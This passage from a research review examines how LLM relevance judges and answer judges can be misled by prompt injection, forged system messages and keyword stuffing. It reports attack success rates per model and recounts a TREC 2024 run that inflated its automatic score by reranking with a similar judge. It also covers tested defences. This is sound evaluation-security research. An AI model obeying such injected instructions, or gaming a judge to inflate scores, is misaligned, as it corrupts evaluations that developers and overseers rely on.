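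Handwritten messages do not always work, even on small models. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, tested Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B as judges of pairs of chatbot answers. A handwritten appeal to choose the altered answer changed about 5% of verdicts. Text from an automated search changed 31% to 32%, and the method that Shi's team had reported as succeeding at least 89% of the time changed only 23% to 24%. Random text of the same length, a control that the studies of relevance judges lack, changed 1% to 2%, so the effect of the handwritten appeal was small but probably real.

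### Differences between models in 2026

The most recent figures are from November 2026. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared judges on 300 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and added a message to the incorrect one. One message was a note to the evaluator claiming that someone had verified the answer and that it should win. Another imitated a message from the system's operator and ordered the judge to pick the answer. The third was a plain statement, written as if by the answer's author, that they had checked it.

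The study covered ordinary language models and 14 decision models, a type introduced in 2026 that returns probabilities for fixed options without writing text. The table shows how many correct verdicts each message reversed for the ordinary models and four of the decision models.

| Judge | Type | Note to the evaluator | Forged system message | Author's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Language model | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
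| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | Language model | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | Language model | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 2.3% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Language model | 77.3% | 42.8% | Not reported |
| DReX-Max | Decision model | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 23.3% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Kev-4B | Decision model | 32.2% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
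| Mercury-Decide | Decision model | 49.0% | 1.2% | 3.2% |

The models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted all three messages almost completely. The note even raised Haiku's accuracy from 75% to 88%, presumably because Haiku treated it as a sign that the answer was flawed. The test was favourable, though, because the prompt told every judge to ignore instructions and claims about grading inside the answers. Neither the basic prompt nor UMBRELA's contains such a warning. The messages were also short and written by hand, so the experiment did not test how these models would respond to wording from an automated search.

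The warning cannot fully explain the low rates, because Qwen3.5-4B received it too. Size alone does not protect a model either. In the Kev family, the share of verdicts that the note reversed rose from 23% for the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 36% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern in rankers. The leading companies' models are presumably much larger, so their resistance probably comes from how the companies trained them.

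Subramanian's results also complicate the explanation that commands mislead models more than claims do. The forged system message was the most explicit command of the three, yet it reversed fewer verdicts than the note in every model that the note often misled. The note reversed Mercury-Decide's verdicts 49% of the time, compared with 1% for the forged system message. The note combines a claim with a recommendation, so it doesn't test the two separately. Still, the pattern makes it more likely that Alaofi's and Vo's results differ partly because they used different models.

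In a test close to relevance judging, Kev-4B also scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 6, and the higher score won. The author's claim then reversed 25% of its correct verdicts, compared with 10% when it saw both answers together. Seeing the correct answer may make a false claim easier to recognise, and a relevance judge never has that advantage. However, separate scoring did not always lead to more reversals. When Jev answered a list of specific yes/no questions about each answer, the note reversed only 5% of its verdicts, compared with 23% in the direct comparison.

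No one seems to have published a test of whether embedded instructions mislead a relevance judge built on a leading model from 2026. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 would probably resist simple messages in passages too, but evaluators often choose small open models to save money, and an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the risk. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B was right on 66% of the pairs in one of Subramanian's two benchmarks, close to Haiku's 70%, but the same note reversed 77% of Qwen's correct verdicts and 2% of Haiku's.

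## Who could exploit a relevance judge, and the recorded cases

In the experiments described so far, researchers could change a passage however they liked. Few people outside a laboratory have both that freedom and a reason to care about a relevance label. The table lists three parties who might want to mislead a relevance judge.

| Party | What it can change | What it gains from a false label | Manipulations open to it |
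|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher whose pages a search company labels | The text of its own pages | Little, and only indirectly | Query, keyword, instruction and sentence injection |
| Participant who ranks a fixed collection | Which passages to return, and in what order | A higher place in the evaluation | None of the four, but it can rank with a copy of the judge |
| Participant whose system writes the text being judged | Every word of that text | A higher place in the evaluation | All four, plus rewriting the text until the judge likes it |

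### Web publishers

A false label can raise a publisher's page in the results only indirectly. The search company has to sample the page for some query, the judge has to overrate it, and the resulting scores have to lead the company to adopt or train a system that favours such pages. That system would also favour every competitor who uses the same trick.

Publishers can't see the relevance labels, but they can see rankings and learn from those alone. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (Bardas, Mordo and colleagues, 2025), students competed to get short documents ranked highly for 15 queries. They did not know the ranking method, but they saw the results of each round and could then revise their documents. In the last three rounds, they also unknowingly competed against GPT-4o, which revised its documents using examples of earlier rankings.

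The researchers measured each change in rank as a share of the largest possible change. With one prompt, GPT-4o's documents rose by 10% on average and the students' rose by 3%. With another, GPT-4o's rose by 5% and the students' fell by 1%. In replays of older competitions, where the students could not respond to GPT-4o's edits, its documents rose by 24% to 35%.

These were meant to be honest improvements, and crowd workers judged 80% of GPT-4o's documents relevant, compared with about 65% of the students'. The workers also checked whether each document was valid, rather than keyword-stuffed or useless. In one of the two sets of games, 27% of the students' documents failed this check, and in the other 8% did. Pressure to rank well may therefore produce some stuffing even in a classroom exercise, although the published figures don't separate stuffed documents from useless ones.

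These games targeted a ranker. A relevance judge is more likely to receive stuffed pages as a side effect of attempts to fool a ranker. Tamber and Lin's tests of search models showed that stuffing can lift a page into the results, which the judge then labels. A search company therefore has to consider stuffed pages even if no publisher knows about relevance judges.

It would be hard to prove that somebody wrote a page to mislead a relevance judge in particular. Stuffed query words look the same whatever their target, and a hidden instruction might be meant for a chatbot that summarises web pages. An instruction that mentioned relevance grades would be better evidence, as would an admission by the publisher.

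### Run uwc1 at TREC 2024

The clearest recorded case of a submission exploiting a relevance judge involved no altered text. In the retrieval task of the TREC 2024 RAG track, participants received 301 queries and returned a ranked list of 100 passages for each. The organisers had fixed the collection beforehand, so participants could choose and order passages but not edit them. The WaterlooClarke team, from the University of Waterloo, submitted a ranked list (which TREC calls a run) named uwc1.

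*Monster Ranking*, the team's paper by Clarke, Huo and Arabzadeh, explains how they made it. They started with two versions of each query, the original and one with a short answer by GPT-4o added. Several search systems produced 15 rankings from these, and the team pooled the top 20 passages from each. GPT-4o then graded every pooled passage on a four-point scale, using a prompt that Faggioli and colleagues had published in 2023.

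Next, GPT-4o compared the highest-graded passages in pairs, comparing each pair in both orders. If the two answers conflicted, the longer passage won. The final ranking followed these preferences first, then the grades, and a combination of the 15 original rankings broke remaining ties. This took 12 minutes and cost about $1 per query, or roughly $300 for the whole set.

UMBRELA, the track's automatic judge, also ran on GPT-4o, so a system much like the judge had already ranked the passages. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reports that the run, uwc1, came 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under those of NIST's assessors. The comparison included about 75 runs, so uwc1 was still in the upper half under the assessors' labels.

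The run achieved this without UMBRELA's prompt. Clarke and Dietz argue that keeping the prompt or model secret would not fully protect an evaluation, because participants could approximate the judge well enough.

The team altered no document, so the case is not evidence about keyword stuffing or injected instructions. It may still be related, because a participant who cannot edit passages can look for ones that the judge already overrates, such as the page about business architects that repeats the query without defining the role. Reranking with a model judge would tend to move such passages to the top. A simple check would be whether uwc1's overrated passages contained unusually many query words, but Clarke and Dietz do not report this.

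The accounts of the team's motive also differ. Clarke and Dietz write that the team designed uwc1 to subvert automatic evaluation. *Monster Ranking*, of which Clarke is also an author, says the aim was to find the best possible ranking regardless of cost, so that others could use it to evaluate cheaper systems. It also notes that the team's runs looked better under model labels, "perhaps because the submissions themselves incorporate an LLM-based evaluation process". NIST's *trec2024 rag retrieval*, which lists the teams' own descriptions of their runs, gives the method for uwc1 but mentions no plan to subvert the evaluation.

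The two aims are compatible, and the gap between 5th and 28th is the same either way. If the earlier account is complete, the case is arguably more worrying, because a team that only wanted a good ranking would have inflated its automatic score by accident. Other teams had used related models for ordinary reasons. In NIST's list, the group h2oloo describes a run in which GPT-4o reordered the results at the last stage, and the group grilllab used GPT-4o-mini to discard irrelevant passages.

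### The dispute over replacing human assessors

Clarke and Dietz were replying to a study of the track by its organisers, Upadhyay and colleagues, who had concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace manual ones for comparing systems. The organisers' implicit answer to uwc1 is that the two sets of labels ranked the runs very similarly overall (Kendall's tau of 0.89), even with uwc1 included.

That answer is reasonable for typical runs, but a single exploit barely changes tau. The 77 runs form 2,926 pairs. A run that moves 23 places changes order with at least 23 others, which by itself lowers tau by only about 0.02. An evaluation could therefore keep a tau near 0.9 while one participant games it with complete success. One gamed run also does not show that the labels are wrong about the other participants.

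Clarke and Dietz object more broadly that much of the high correlation comes from telling good systems from bad ones, whereas researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. Among the 20 runs that the human assessors scored highest, tau was only 0.51, so the two sets of labels disagreed about the order of 24% of pairs. UMBRELA's top run would have come fifth under the manual labels, and the manual winner came sixth under UMBRELA's.

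Some of this is probably noise, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge, because NIST's assessors covered only 27 queries and the published comparison has no error bars. Runs near the top also tend to have similar scores, so a second team of human assessors might well have changed their order too. The 0.51 means that UMBRELA's labels are a poor guide to the order of the leading runs, but without results from a second team, we can't tell how much better other people would have done.

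Ranking with a model judge is not necessarily cheating, since it can also improve results by human standards. For another run, uwc2, the team had GPT-4o grade the first 25 passages of the track's baseline run and moved those with higher grades up. This raised the baseline from 7th to 3rd place under UMBRELA's labels and from 9th to 4th under the human assessors' labels.

It isn't clear why the same general method helped uwc2 so much more than uwc1. uwc2 may have benefited from starting with a strong ranking and keeping its order wherever grades were equal, while uwc1 let GPT-4o's preferences override everything else. The rule that favoured longer passages may also have hurt uwc1.

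Clarke and Dietz conclude from such gains that developers have good reason to build model judges into their systems, and that the judges will then lose their value as a measure. They quote Ian Soboroff of NIST, who regards retrieval and evaluation as the same problem because both require deciding whether a document is relevant. To estimate the effect, they reordered every submitted run by UMBRELA's labels and scored it with the same labels. The table compares the agreement with human assessors before and after the reordering.

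| Runs compared | Kendall's tau, runs as submitted | Kendall's tau, all runs reordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

Twelve of the reordered runs had a near-perfect nDCG of more than 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels. An evaluator who relied on the automatic scores would think search was nearly solved.

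The fall in tau is harder to interpret. Agreement on the top 20 runs was already low before the reordering and fell by only 0.07, although Clarke and Dietz stress the low agreement among the leading runs. Most of the new disagreement was further down the ranking. The reordering also made the runs more alike, and similar runs are hard to rank consistently with any labels. The negative value for the top 5 is based on only ten pairs of runs, seven of which were in opposite orders in the two rankings.

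The simulation is also a worst case, because every system had access to the exact labels later used to score it. But UMBRELA is open source, so participants could have produced nearly the same labels themselves, and uwc1 gained 23 places with a different prompt.

The 2025 results, whose automatic labels came from an ensemble of newer models, allow a limited check. The track overview by Upadhyay and colleagues lists scores for 46 runs. The same ten runs ranked in the top ten under both human and automatic labels, with the first two in the same order. Within those ten, however, the published nDCG scores give a tau of only about 0.51 between the two rankings. The human scores cover just 22 topics, so noise may again explain part of the disagreement.

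One of the organisers' own 2025 runs used a reranker based on Qwen3-32B, a model closely related to one of the judges in the ensemble. The run came seventh under both sets of labels, so the shared model family gave it no visible advantage. But the organisers were not trying to exploit the judges, and a team that copied the whole ensemble might do better.

Clarke and Dietz revised their paper in January 2026 and still maintain that model labels can't replace human ones. The two sides of the dispute have also worked together. Clarke and Dietz joined Nick Craswell, who co-wrote the UMBRELA study, and others to write *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which sets out the benefits of model labels alongside doubts about their reliability and validity.

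### Systems and people that write the judged text

Participants have much more freedom when their system writes the text that the judge reads. In two of the 2025 RAG track's tasks, systems wrote answers of up to 400 words and cited a passage for each claim. The organisers used models to extract the important facts from relevant documents, and GPT-4.1 decided which of these facts each answer fully supported. The main score was the share of essential facts that GPT-4.1 marked as fully supported. GPT-OSS-120B checked whether the cited passages supported the sentences that cited them.

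A participant could, in principle, put an instruction to GPT-4.1 into an answer, or have the system rewrite the answer until a similar judge gave it full marks. Repeating the question would be even easier, and would look natural at the start of an answer. In Vo's experiments, English instructions often misled the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which gives some reason for concern about the second judge. However, that was a different task, and the larger model may be more resistant.

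The citation check also exposes the judge to text from two sources, the participant who writes the sentence and the web publisher who wrote the cited passage. Even a participant who cannot edit the passage can choose one that the judge is likely to accept.

NIST's assessors also evaluated answers by hand, which makes open manipulation risky. Anyone who read the answer could see an instruction to the judge, and the team named on the submission would find it hard to explain as anything but cheating. A team that reranked with a model judge to inflate its score would be much harder to catch, because this kind of reranking also has a legitimate purpose, as uwc2 shows.

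In "LLMs - You Can't Please Them All", a public competition on the data science site Kaggle, entrants tried to mislead several language models into giving the same essay different grades. Vo and colleagues based their injected instructions on this competition. It gave people a reason to look for weaknesses in model judges, but it doesn't show how often people would exploit them uninvited. Its judges graded essays for quality, so a trick that worked there might fail against a judge that compares a passage with a query.

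Researchers who submit papers have a stronger motive than web publishers, because a good review directly improves a paper's chances of acceptance. They need only one review to go well, and they know roughly what the reviewer will be asked to do, whereas a web publisher doesn't know which query a judge will see beside the page, or whether a judge will see the page at all. Some researchers have put hidden instructions to AI reviewers in real manuscripts, like the one in the peer-review experiment.

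## What false labels do to system comparisons and training data

Most evaluators compare systems by their average scores and never look at individual labels, so a false label does the most damage when it raises one system's score more than another's. Whether this happens depends on which systems return the overrated passages.

### How two stuffed passages change the winner

Suppose system L ranks passages by matching words and system S by comparing meanings. For the lentil query, L returns two keyword-stuffed passages about the harbour tram, then a passage with a usable but unclear answer. S returns that passage first, then a lentil recipe that doesn't mention storage, then an irrelevant passage. The table gives nDCG@3 with linear gains, assuming the collection contains no other relevant passage.

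| Labels | L's grades | L's nDCG@3 | S's grades | S's nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 0, 2 | 0.38 | 2, 1, 0 | 1.00 |
| Judge gives both stuffed passages a 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.84 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.84 |
| Judge gives the stuffed passages a 3 and a 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 0.97 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| Judge raises every passage by one grade | 1, 1, 3 | 0.66 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 |

With correct labels, the ideal order is 2, 1, 0, which has a DCG of 2 + 1/1.585 = 2.63. L earns credit only for its third passage, 2/2 = 1, so its nDCG is 1/2.63 = 0.38. If the judge gives the stuffed passages a 3 and a 1, L's DCG rises to 3 + 1/1.585 + 2/2 = 4.63. The ideal order becomes 3, 2, 1, with a DCG of 4.76. The judge labelled all three of S's passages correctly, so S's DCG is still 2.63. But its nDCG falls from 1 to 0.55 because the ideal order now includes a page about a tram that S didn't return.

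Milder errors matter too. Two false labels of 1, which binary scoring would ignore, are enough to bring the systems level.

An evaluation averages over many queries. S leads L by 0.62 on a query with correct labels and trails by 0.42 on a query with the larger errors. If all other queries keep their true scores, L overtakes S once the errors affect 0.62/(0.62 + 0.42), or about 60%, of the queries. With the exponential version of nDCG, which gives more weight to a label of 3, the threshold is about 50%.

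The threshold is this high only because S is so much better. If S led by 0.05 on the unaffected queries, errors on 11% of queries, or nine of the 76 in TREC DL 2022, would be enough. Good systems are often closer than that. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) compared two rerankers that scored 0.731 and 0.734 on TREC DL 2019 under human labels.

The result also depends on the measure. Precision is the share of returned passages that are relevant. In this example, the systems start with equal precision because each returns one passage with a grade of 2, so a single query with the larger errors would put L ahead. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage. S already has the maximum reciprocal rank, so these errors could at most let L tie with S.

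### Inflation that favours neither system

The last row of the table shows why a lenient judge can still rank systems correctly. Raising every grade by one adds the same amount, 2.13, to the DCG of both lists. S stays ahead, but its nDCG lead shrinks from 0.62 to 0.34 because the ideal DCG also rises.

Real judges overrate only some passages. For binary labels, suppose that a judge accepts a share *f* of the non-relevant passages and misses a share *m* of the relevant ones, whichever system returned them. A system with true precision *P* then has an expected measured precision of

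$$P(1-m) + (1-P)f = f + P(1-m-f)$$

As long as *f* and *m* add up to less than 1, a better system still gets a higher expected score. GPT-4's error rates with the basic prompt, 35% and 11%, give an expected score of 0.35 + 0.54*P*, so a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 5.4. With Command-R+'s rates, 77% and 1%, it shrinks to 2.2. With only 50 or 100 queries, noise can easily hide a gap of 2 points. This supports Yu and colleagues' warning that inflated labels may mask real differences between systems.

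Balog and colleagues compared two rerankers on TREC DL 2019. Under human labels, RankT5 beat the other reranker by 0.731 to 0.673, a highly significant difference. Under labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the scores were 0.916 and 0.881, and the difference was no longer significant.

The argument fails if *f* differs between systems. Suppose true precision is 60% for S and 50% for L, and the judge has GPT-4's error rates on S, accepting 35% of its non-relevant passages. L then scores higher than S if the judge accepts more than 46% of L's non-relevant passages.

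Several comparisons suggest that models often inflate relevance labels evenly enough across systems to preserve most of the ranking. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) had five models label passages from TREC DL 2020. Agreement with the human labels was low, at 0.32 to 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Without examples in the prompt, Spearman's correlation between the system rankings based on model labels and those based on human labels was still 0.73 to 0.84 for nDCG@10. The researchers conclude that the models were more lenient across all systems and did not favour particular ones.

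They infer this from the rankings, however, and do not report separate false positive rates for each system. They also kept human labels for part of the data, which would tend to make the rankings more similar. Even very bad labels can produce a moderately similar ranking. When Gienapp and colleagues treated the remaining passages as non-relevant, alpha was −0.34, but the correlation for precision at depth 50 was still 0.70.

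The Brazilian legal collection provides a more direct test because the models labelled every pair the auditors had judged. Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 search systems with each set of labels. The table shows Kendall's tau between each ranking and the one based on the auditors' combined labels. Bias is the average difference from the auditors' mean on a scale of 0 to 2, and recall is the share of known relevant documents that a system finds.

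| Model and prompt | Bias | nDCG@10 | Reciprocal rank | Precision@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, score only | +0.08 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with justification | +0.18 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5-mini, score only | +0.47 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-mini, with justification | +0.45 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Sabiazinho-4, score only | +0.47 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
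| Sabiazinho-4, with justification | +0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The least inflated labels gave one of the least accurate system rankings. GPT-5-mini judged 597 documents at least partially relevant, compared with 299 in the combined human labels, but its labels reproduced the order of systems by nDCG@10 better than DeepSeek's did with the same kind of prompt. The size of the bias is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the ranking.

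Precision and recall were less stable than nDCG, probably because they count a false "partially relevant" label the same as a correct "relevant" one, while nDCG gives it less weight. The collection has only 46 queries, though, and most of the confidence intervals extend below 0.9, a common threshold for treating two rankings as equivalent.

Two sets of human labels can also agree only modestly and still rank systems in nearly the same order. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) cites two independent sets of human labels for TREC-6, an evaluation from the 1990s. Agreement between the labels had a kappa of only 0.52, but the system rankings they produced had a tau of 0.90.

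Completely random labels can still distort system comparisons. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes a 2001 experiment in which Soboroff and two colleagues marked random documents from TREC pools as relevant, which made the best systems look like the worst. A later analysis explained that random labels reward systems for returning the same documents as other systems, while the best systems stand out by finding relevant documents that others miss. Errors unrelated to content can therefore hurt an unusually good system if they are frequent enough.

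### Errors tied to query words

Keyword stuffing is unlikely to raise all systems' scores equally. A system like BM25 puts passages with many query words near the top, including some that don't answer the query. If the judge also mistakes query words for relevance, it will accept more bad results from BM25 than from a system that ranks by meaning. Alaofi and colleagues point out that many non-relevant passages in a typical pool are there because they contain the query's words.

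The published comparisons on unaltered text give this little support, though it is plausible. Balog and colleagues scored BM25, seven rerankers based on language models, and several artificial rankings built from the human labels. They used four Gemini models with UMBRELA's prompt as judges. The table shows nDCG@10 for some of the rankings on TREC DL 2019.

| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini v1 Nano | Gemini v1 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
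|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.607 | 0.772 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.633 | 0.907 | 0.916 |
| Pairwise reranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.623 | 0.937 | 0.947 |
| Best order according to the human labels | 0.892 | 0.582 | 0.896 | 0.864 |

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, BM25 gained 0.21 and the two rerankers gained 0.19 and 0.20, so word matching brought hardly any advantage. With the older v1 Pro, BM25 gained 0.27 and the rerankers 0.18 and 0.19. BM25's larger gain might reflect a bias toward matching words, but a low score also has more room to rise. The rerankers only reordered BM25's first 100 results, so their passages had also been selected for query words. A system that retrieves passages by meaning from the whole collection would be a better comparison.

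The Brazilian data can't answer the question either. Eight of the 15 systems were versions of BM25, and seven of those took the first seven places by nDCG@10 under the human labels. A judge that favoured word matching would also have put those seven at the top.

Balog and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as the judge, strongly favoured rerankers based on language models. Under human labels, the best possible reordering easily beat all of these rerankers, but Gemini scored every one of them above it. Selective inflation can therefore change which system ranks first, though here it favoured systems that resembled the judge rather than BM25.

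Part of the reversal may come from the design. The best order is perfect only for the labels used to build it, and a second human assessor's labels would probably have lowered its score too. Balog and colleagues did not measure by how much. Nano's labels had a kappa close to 0 and contained almost no information. With those labels, all the rankings scored about 0.6, and BM25 finished slightly ahead of the best order.

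Deliberate keyword stuffing may benefit search systems that use neural networks rather than those that count words. Tamber and Lin put one copy of the query at the start of random passages and tested five neural retrievers and four neural rerankers. Four of the retrievers placed such a passage in the top five in at most 4% of cases, and the fifth did so in 18%. The rerankers did so in 9% to 37%. Some of the gap arises because the retrievers had to choose from millions of passages and the rerankers from only about 100. But if the judge then overrated the stuffed passages, a search engine with one of these rerankers could improve its score relative to one without it.

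### No full test with altered documents

No one appears to have stuffed the documents in a collection, had a model relabel them, and then re-scored a full set of search systems. The worked example shows that a reversal is possible, but how often it would happen is unknown.

Several studies come close to measuring how manipulated passages affect system comparisons. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in their best-order ranking, then scored the ranking again with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ranking's nDCG@10 changed from 0.883 to 0.868 on TREC DL 2019 and from 0.818 to 0.825 on TREC DL 2020, and neither change was significant. However, the rewriting was harmless and covered only one ranking. Clarke and Dietz re-scored all the runs in their simulation, but they changed the order of the results and left the documents alone. Vo and colleagues did alter the passages, but they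 report only label errors and leave the effects on question-answering systems to future work.

A proper test would have to rerun every system on the altered collection, because stuffing changes which passages a system returns as well as how the judge labels them. Relabelling old results would capture only the change in labels. The researchers would also have to decide how many documents to stuff, and for which queries, because that largely determines whether the errors reach the threshold for reversing a comparison between systems.

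### Does agreement hide gullibility?

Without such a test, evaluators usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with people. Alaofi and colleagues argue that overall agreement misses important patterns of failure, including being misled by stuffed keywords. Their data support a weaker version of this claim.

Cohen's kappa correlates with average error at −0.678 in the keyword tests and −0.582 in the instruction tests, so agreement accounts for about 46% and 34% of the variance in error. A judge with a higher kappa therefore tends to have a lower average error, but it may still be easy to mislead.

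The correlations are also imprecise. Treating the 27 combinations as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.84 to −0.40 for keywords and −0.79 to −0.26 for instructions. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each model appears three times and so the combinations are not independent.

Two prompts can have similar kappa values even when one leaves the model more easily misled by keyword stuffing. The published rates for GPT-4 imply a binary kappa of about 0.47 with the basic prompt and 0.49 with the rationale prompt. However, with the basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of random strings containing the query as perfectly relevant, and Alaofi and colleagues found the rationale prompt less susceptible to such errors.

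This is possible because an ordinary sample contains few passages that would expose the weakness. If 1% of the passages are stuffed, misjudging all of them lowers a judge's accuracy by only one percentage point. Unaltered passages with many query words can also reveal the weakness, which may be why the correlation is as strong as it is.

Kappa can't measure gullibility within a gullibility test either. Every correct label there is 0, so if a judge answers 0 for 80% of the passages, both the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are 80%, and kappa is 0. Kappa would also be 0 for a judge that was right 99% of the time. Mohtadi and Demartini describe a milder form of this problem in ordinary relevance data, where kappa falls towards 0 when nearly all the passages in a group have the same label. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which is more stable when one label dominates. AC1 would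 distinguish the two judges, but it couldn't reveal a weakness that the sample doesn't test.

### Rankers trained on model labels

Relevance labels also serve as training data. A ranker typically learns from examples of passages that should score high or low for a query. If a judge gives the stuffed tram passage a 3 and gives a real answer in different words a 1, training pushes the ranker to prefer the tram passage. Enough examples like this could teach the ranker to treat repetition of the query as a sign of quality, even on pages that no judge has seen.

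Alaofi and colleagues warn of this risk but do not test it, and no one else seems to have tested it directly. A direct test would be to train the same ranker twice on the same passages, once with human labels and once with model labels, and compare how the two versions rank stuffed passages.

The version trained on human labels is essential because rankers trained this way already place stuffed passages too high. MonoT5 was trained on MS MARCO, which people labelled, yet in Tamber and Lin's experiments its large version put a random passage with one copy of the query in the top five 26% of the time. In the same experiments, fine-tuning the retriever E5 on labelled data had mixed effects. The share of random passages that reached its top five fell from 18% to 0% when they contained one copy of the query, but rose from 38% to 47% when they contained three.

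Training on model labels might even make a ranker more resistant to keyword stuffing. GPT-4o almost never gave a 2 or a 3 to unrelated passages containing the query, so its labels would mark many stuffed passages as bad examples. Gemma-3-4B gave most such passages a 3 in the tests by Yu and colleagues, so its labels would probably make a ranker less resistant. The effect should also depend on how many stuffed passages the training data contains.

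Most training passages are ordinary text, and model labels for such text can be useful despite their errors. When Clarke and Dietz reordered every TREC 2024 run by UMBRELA's labels, the results consistently improved according to human judgments. This suggests that a ranker trained on similar labels could also improve, at least at first. But Clarke and Dietz predict that human and model evaluations will diverge as more developers train on automatic labels. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

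An evaluator might not notice the effect of false labels because, as Soboroff argues, no system can score higher than the labels used to test it. A system that is right where the judge is wrong therefore loses points. In the worked example, a system can get a perfect score under the false labels only by ranking the stuffed tram passage first. If the same judge supplies both the training and test labels, a ranker that learns to do this will appear to have improved.

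*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how far scores can rise when developers tailor a system to the model that judges it. The researchers modified Crucible, which writes answers from retrieved documents, to produce text suited to a model judge. It reached near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the prompt or the list of facts a good answer should contain, leaked or were predictable. The experiment did not involve training a ranker or stuffing passages.

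## Defences that have been tested and safeguards that have been proposed

Researchers have put more effort into misleading model judges than into protecting them. Al Masoud and colleagues sort 45 studies of judge security into five categories, none of which is for defences of the judge itself. Some work does address defences for judges in general. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), for example, covers 15 attacks and 8 defences. Only two teams seem to have published tests of defences for judges of search relevance. Tamber and Lin tried extra rules in the judge's prompt and a classifier that flags altered passages. Vo and colleagues tried a second model that deletes injected text before the judge reads the passage.

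### Two extra rules in the prompt

Tamber and Lin added two rules to the basic prompt for GPT-4o. Under the first, the judge must give a 0 if the passage contains harmful material unrelated to the query. Under the second, it may not give a 3 if the passage includes random content with no meaningful connection to the query. The table shows S@3 and then S@2+ for each manipulation, averaged over all positions and numbers of insertions. The last row gives the MAE against human labels.

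| Test | DL 2019, basic prompt | DL 2019, with rules | DL 2020, basic prompt | DL 2020, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence in a relevant passage | 42.5% / 96.6% | 9.8% / 89.5% | 42.2% / 95.0% | 11.1% / 90.5% |
| Hateful sentence in a relevant passage | 24.0% / 76.9% | 0.9% / 16.9% | 23.7% / 78.4% | 1.2% / 17.3% |
| Query in an irrelevant passage | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
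| Keywords in an irrelevant passage | 0.3% / 0.6% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| MAE against human labels | 0.563 | 0.637 | 0.461 | 0.564 |

GPT-4o mostly followed the rule, which forbids only a 3. In the 2019 data, the share of 2s rose from 54% to 80%, and 2 is the grade that the scale's wording suggests for an answer mixed with unrelated text. Tamber and Lin still consider the remaining success rates arguably high, presumably because nearly 90% of passages with a random sentence received a 2 or a 3. The share of 0s and 1s also rose, from 3% to about 11%, and those labels are errors if the passages contained an answer. For an evaluator who uses binary labels, this rise in 0s and 1s would be the rule's only effect, because a 2 and a 3 count the same.

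The rule about harmful material had a much larger effect on S@2+ because it requires a score of 0, but about 17% of passages with a hateful sentence still received at least a 2.

Both rules together made GPT-4o agree less with the human assessors. MAE rose by the equivalent of one extra one-grade error for every 14 passages in 2019 and every 10 in 2020. Tamber and Lin leave the cause to further study. One possibility is that web extracts often contain a stray caption or a sentence left over from another topic, and that GPT-4o now grades such passages below 3 where the assessors gave a 3. This can't be confirmed from the published figures because MAE doesn't show the direction of the errors. The figures also don't show whether the rules changed how any search systems ranked against each other, which would be a more serious problem.

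The experiment provides little evidence about keyword stuffing. GPT-4o already rejected almost every unrelated passage containing query words, so the new rules had almost nothing to improve. Neither rule mentions repetition of the query, either. A more useful test, which no one appears to have published, would give an easily misled judge such as Gemma-3-4B a rule that repeating a question does not answer it.

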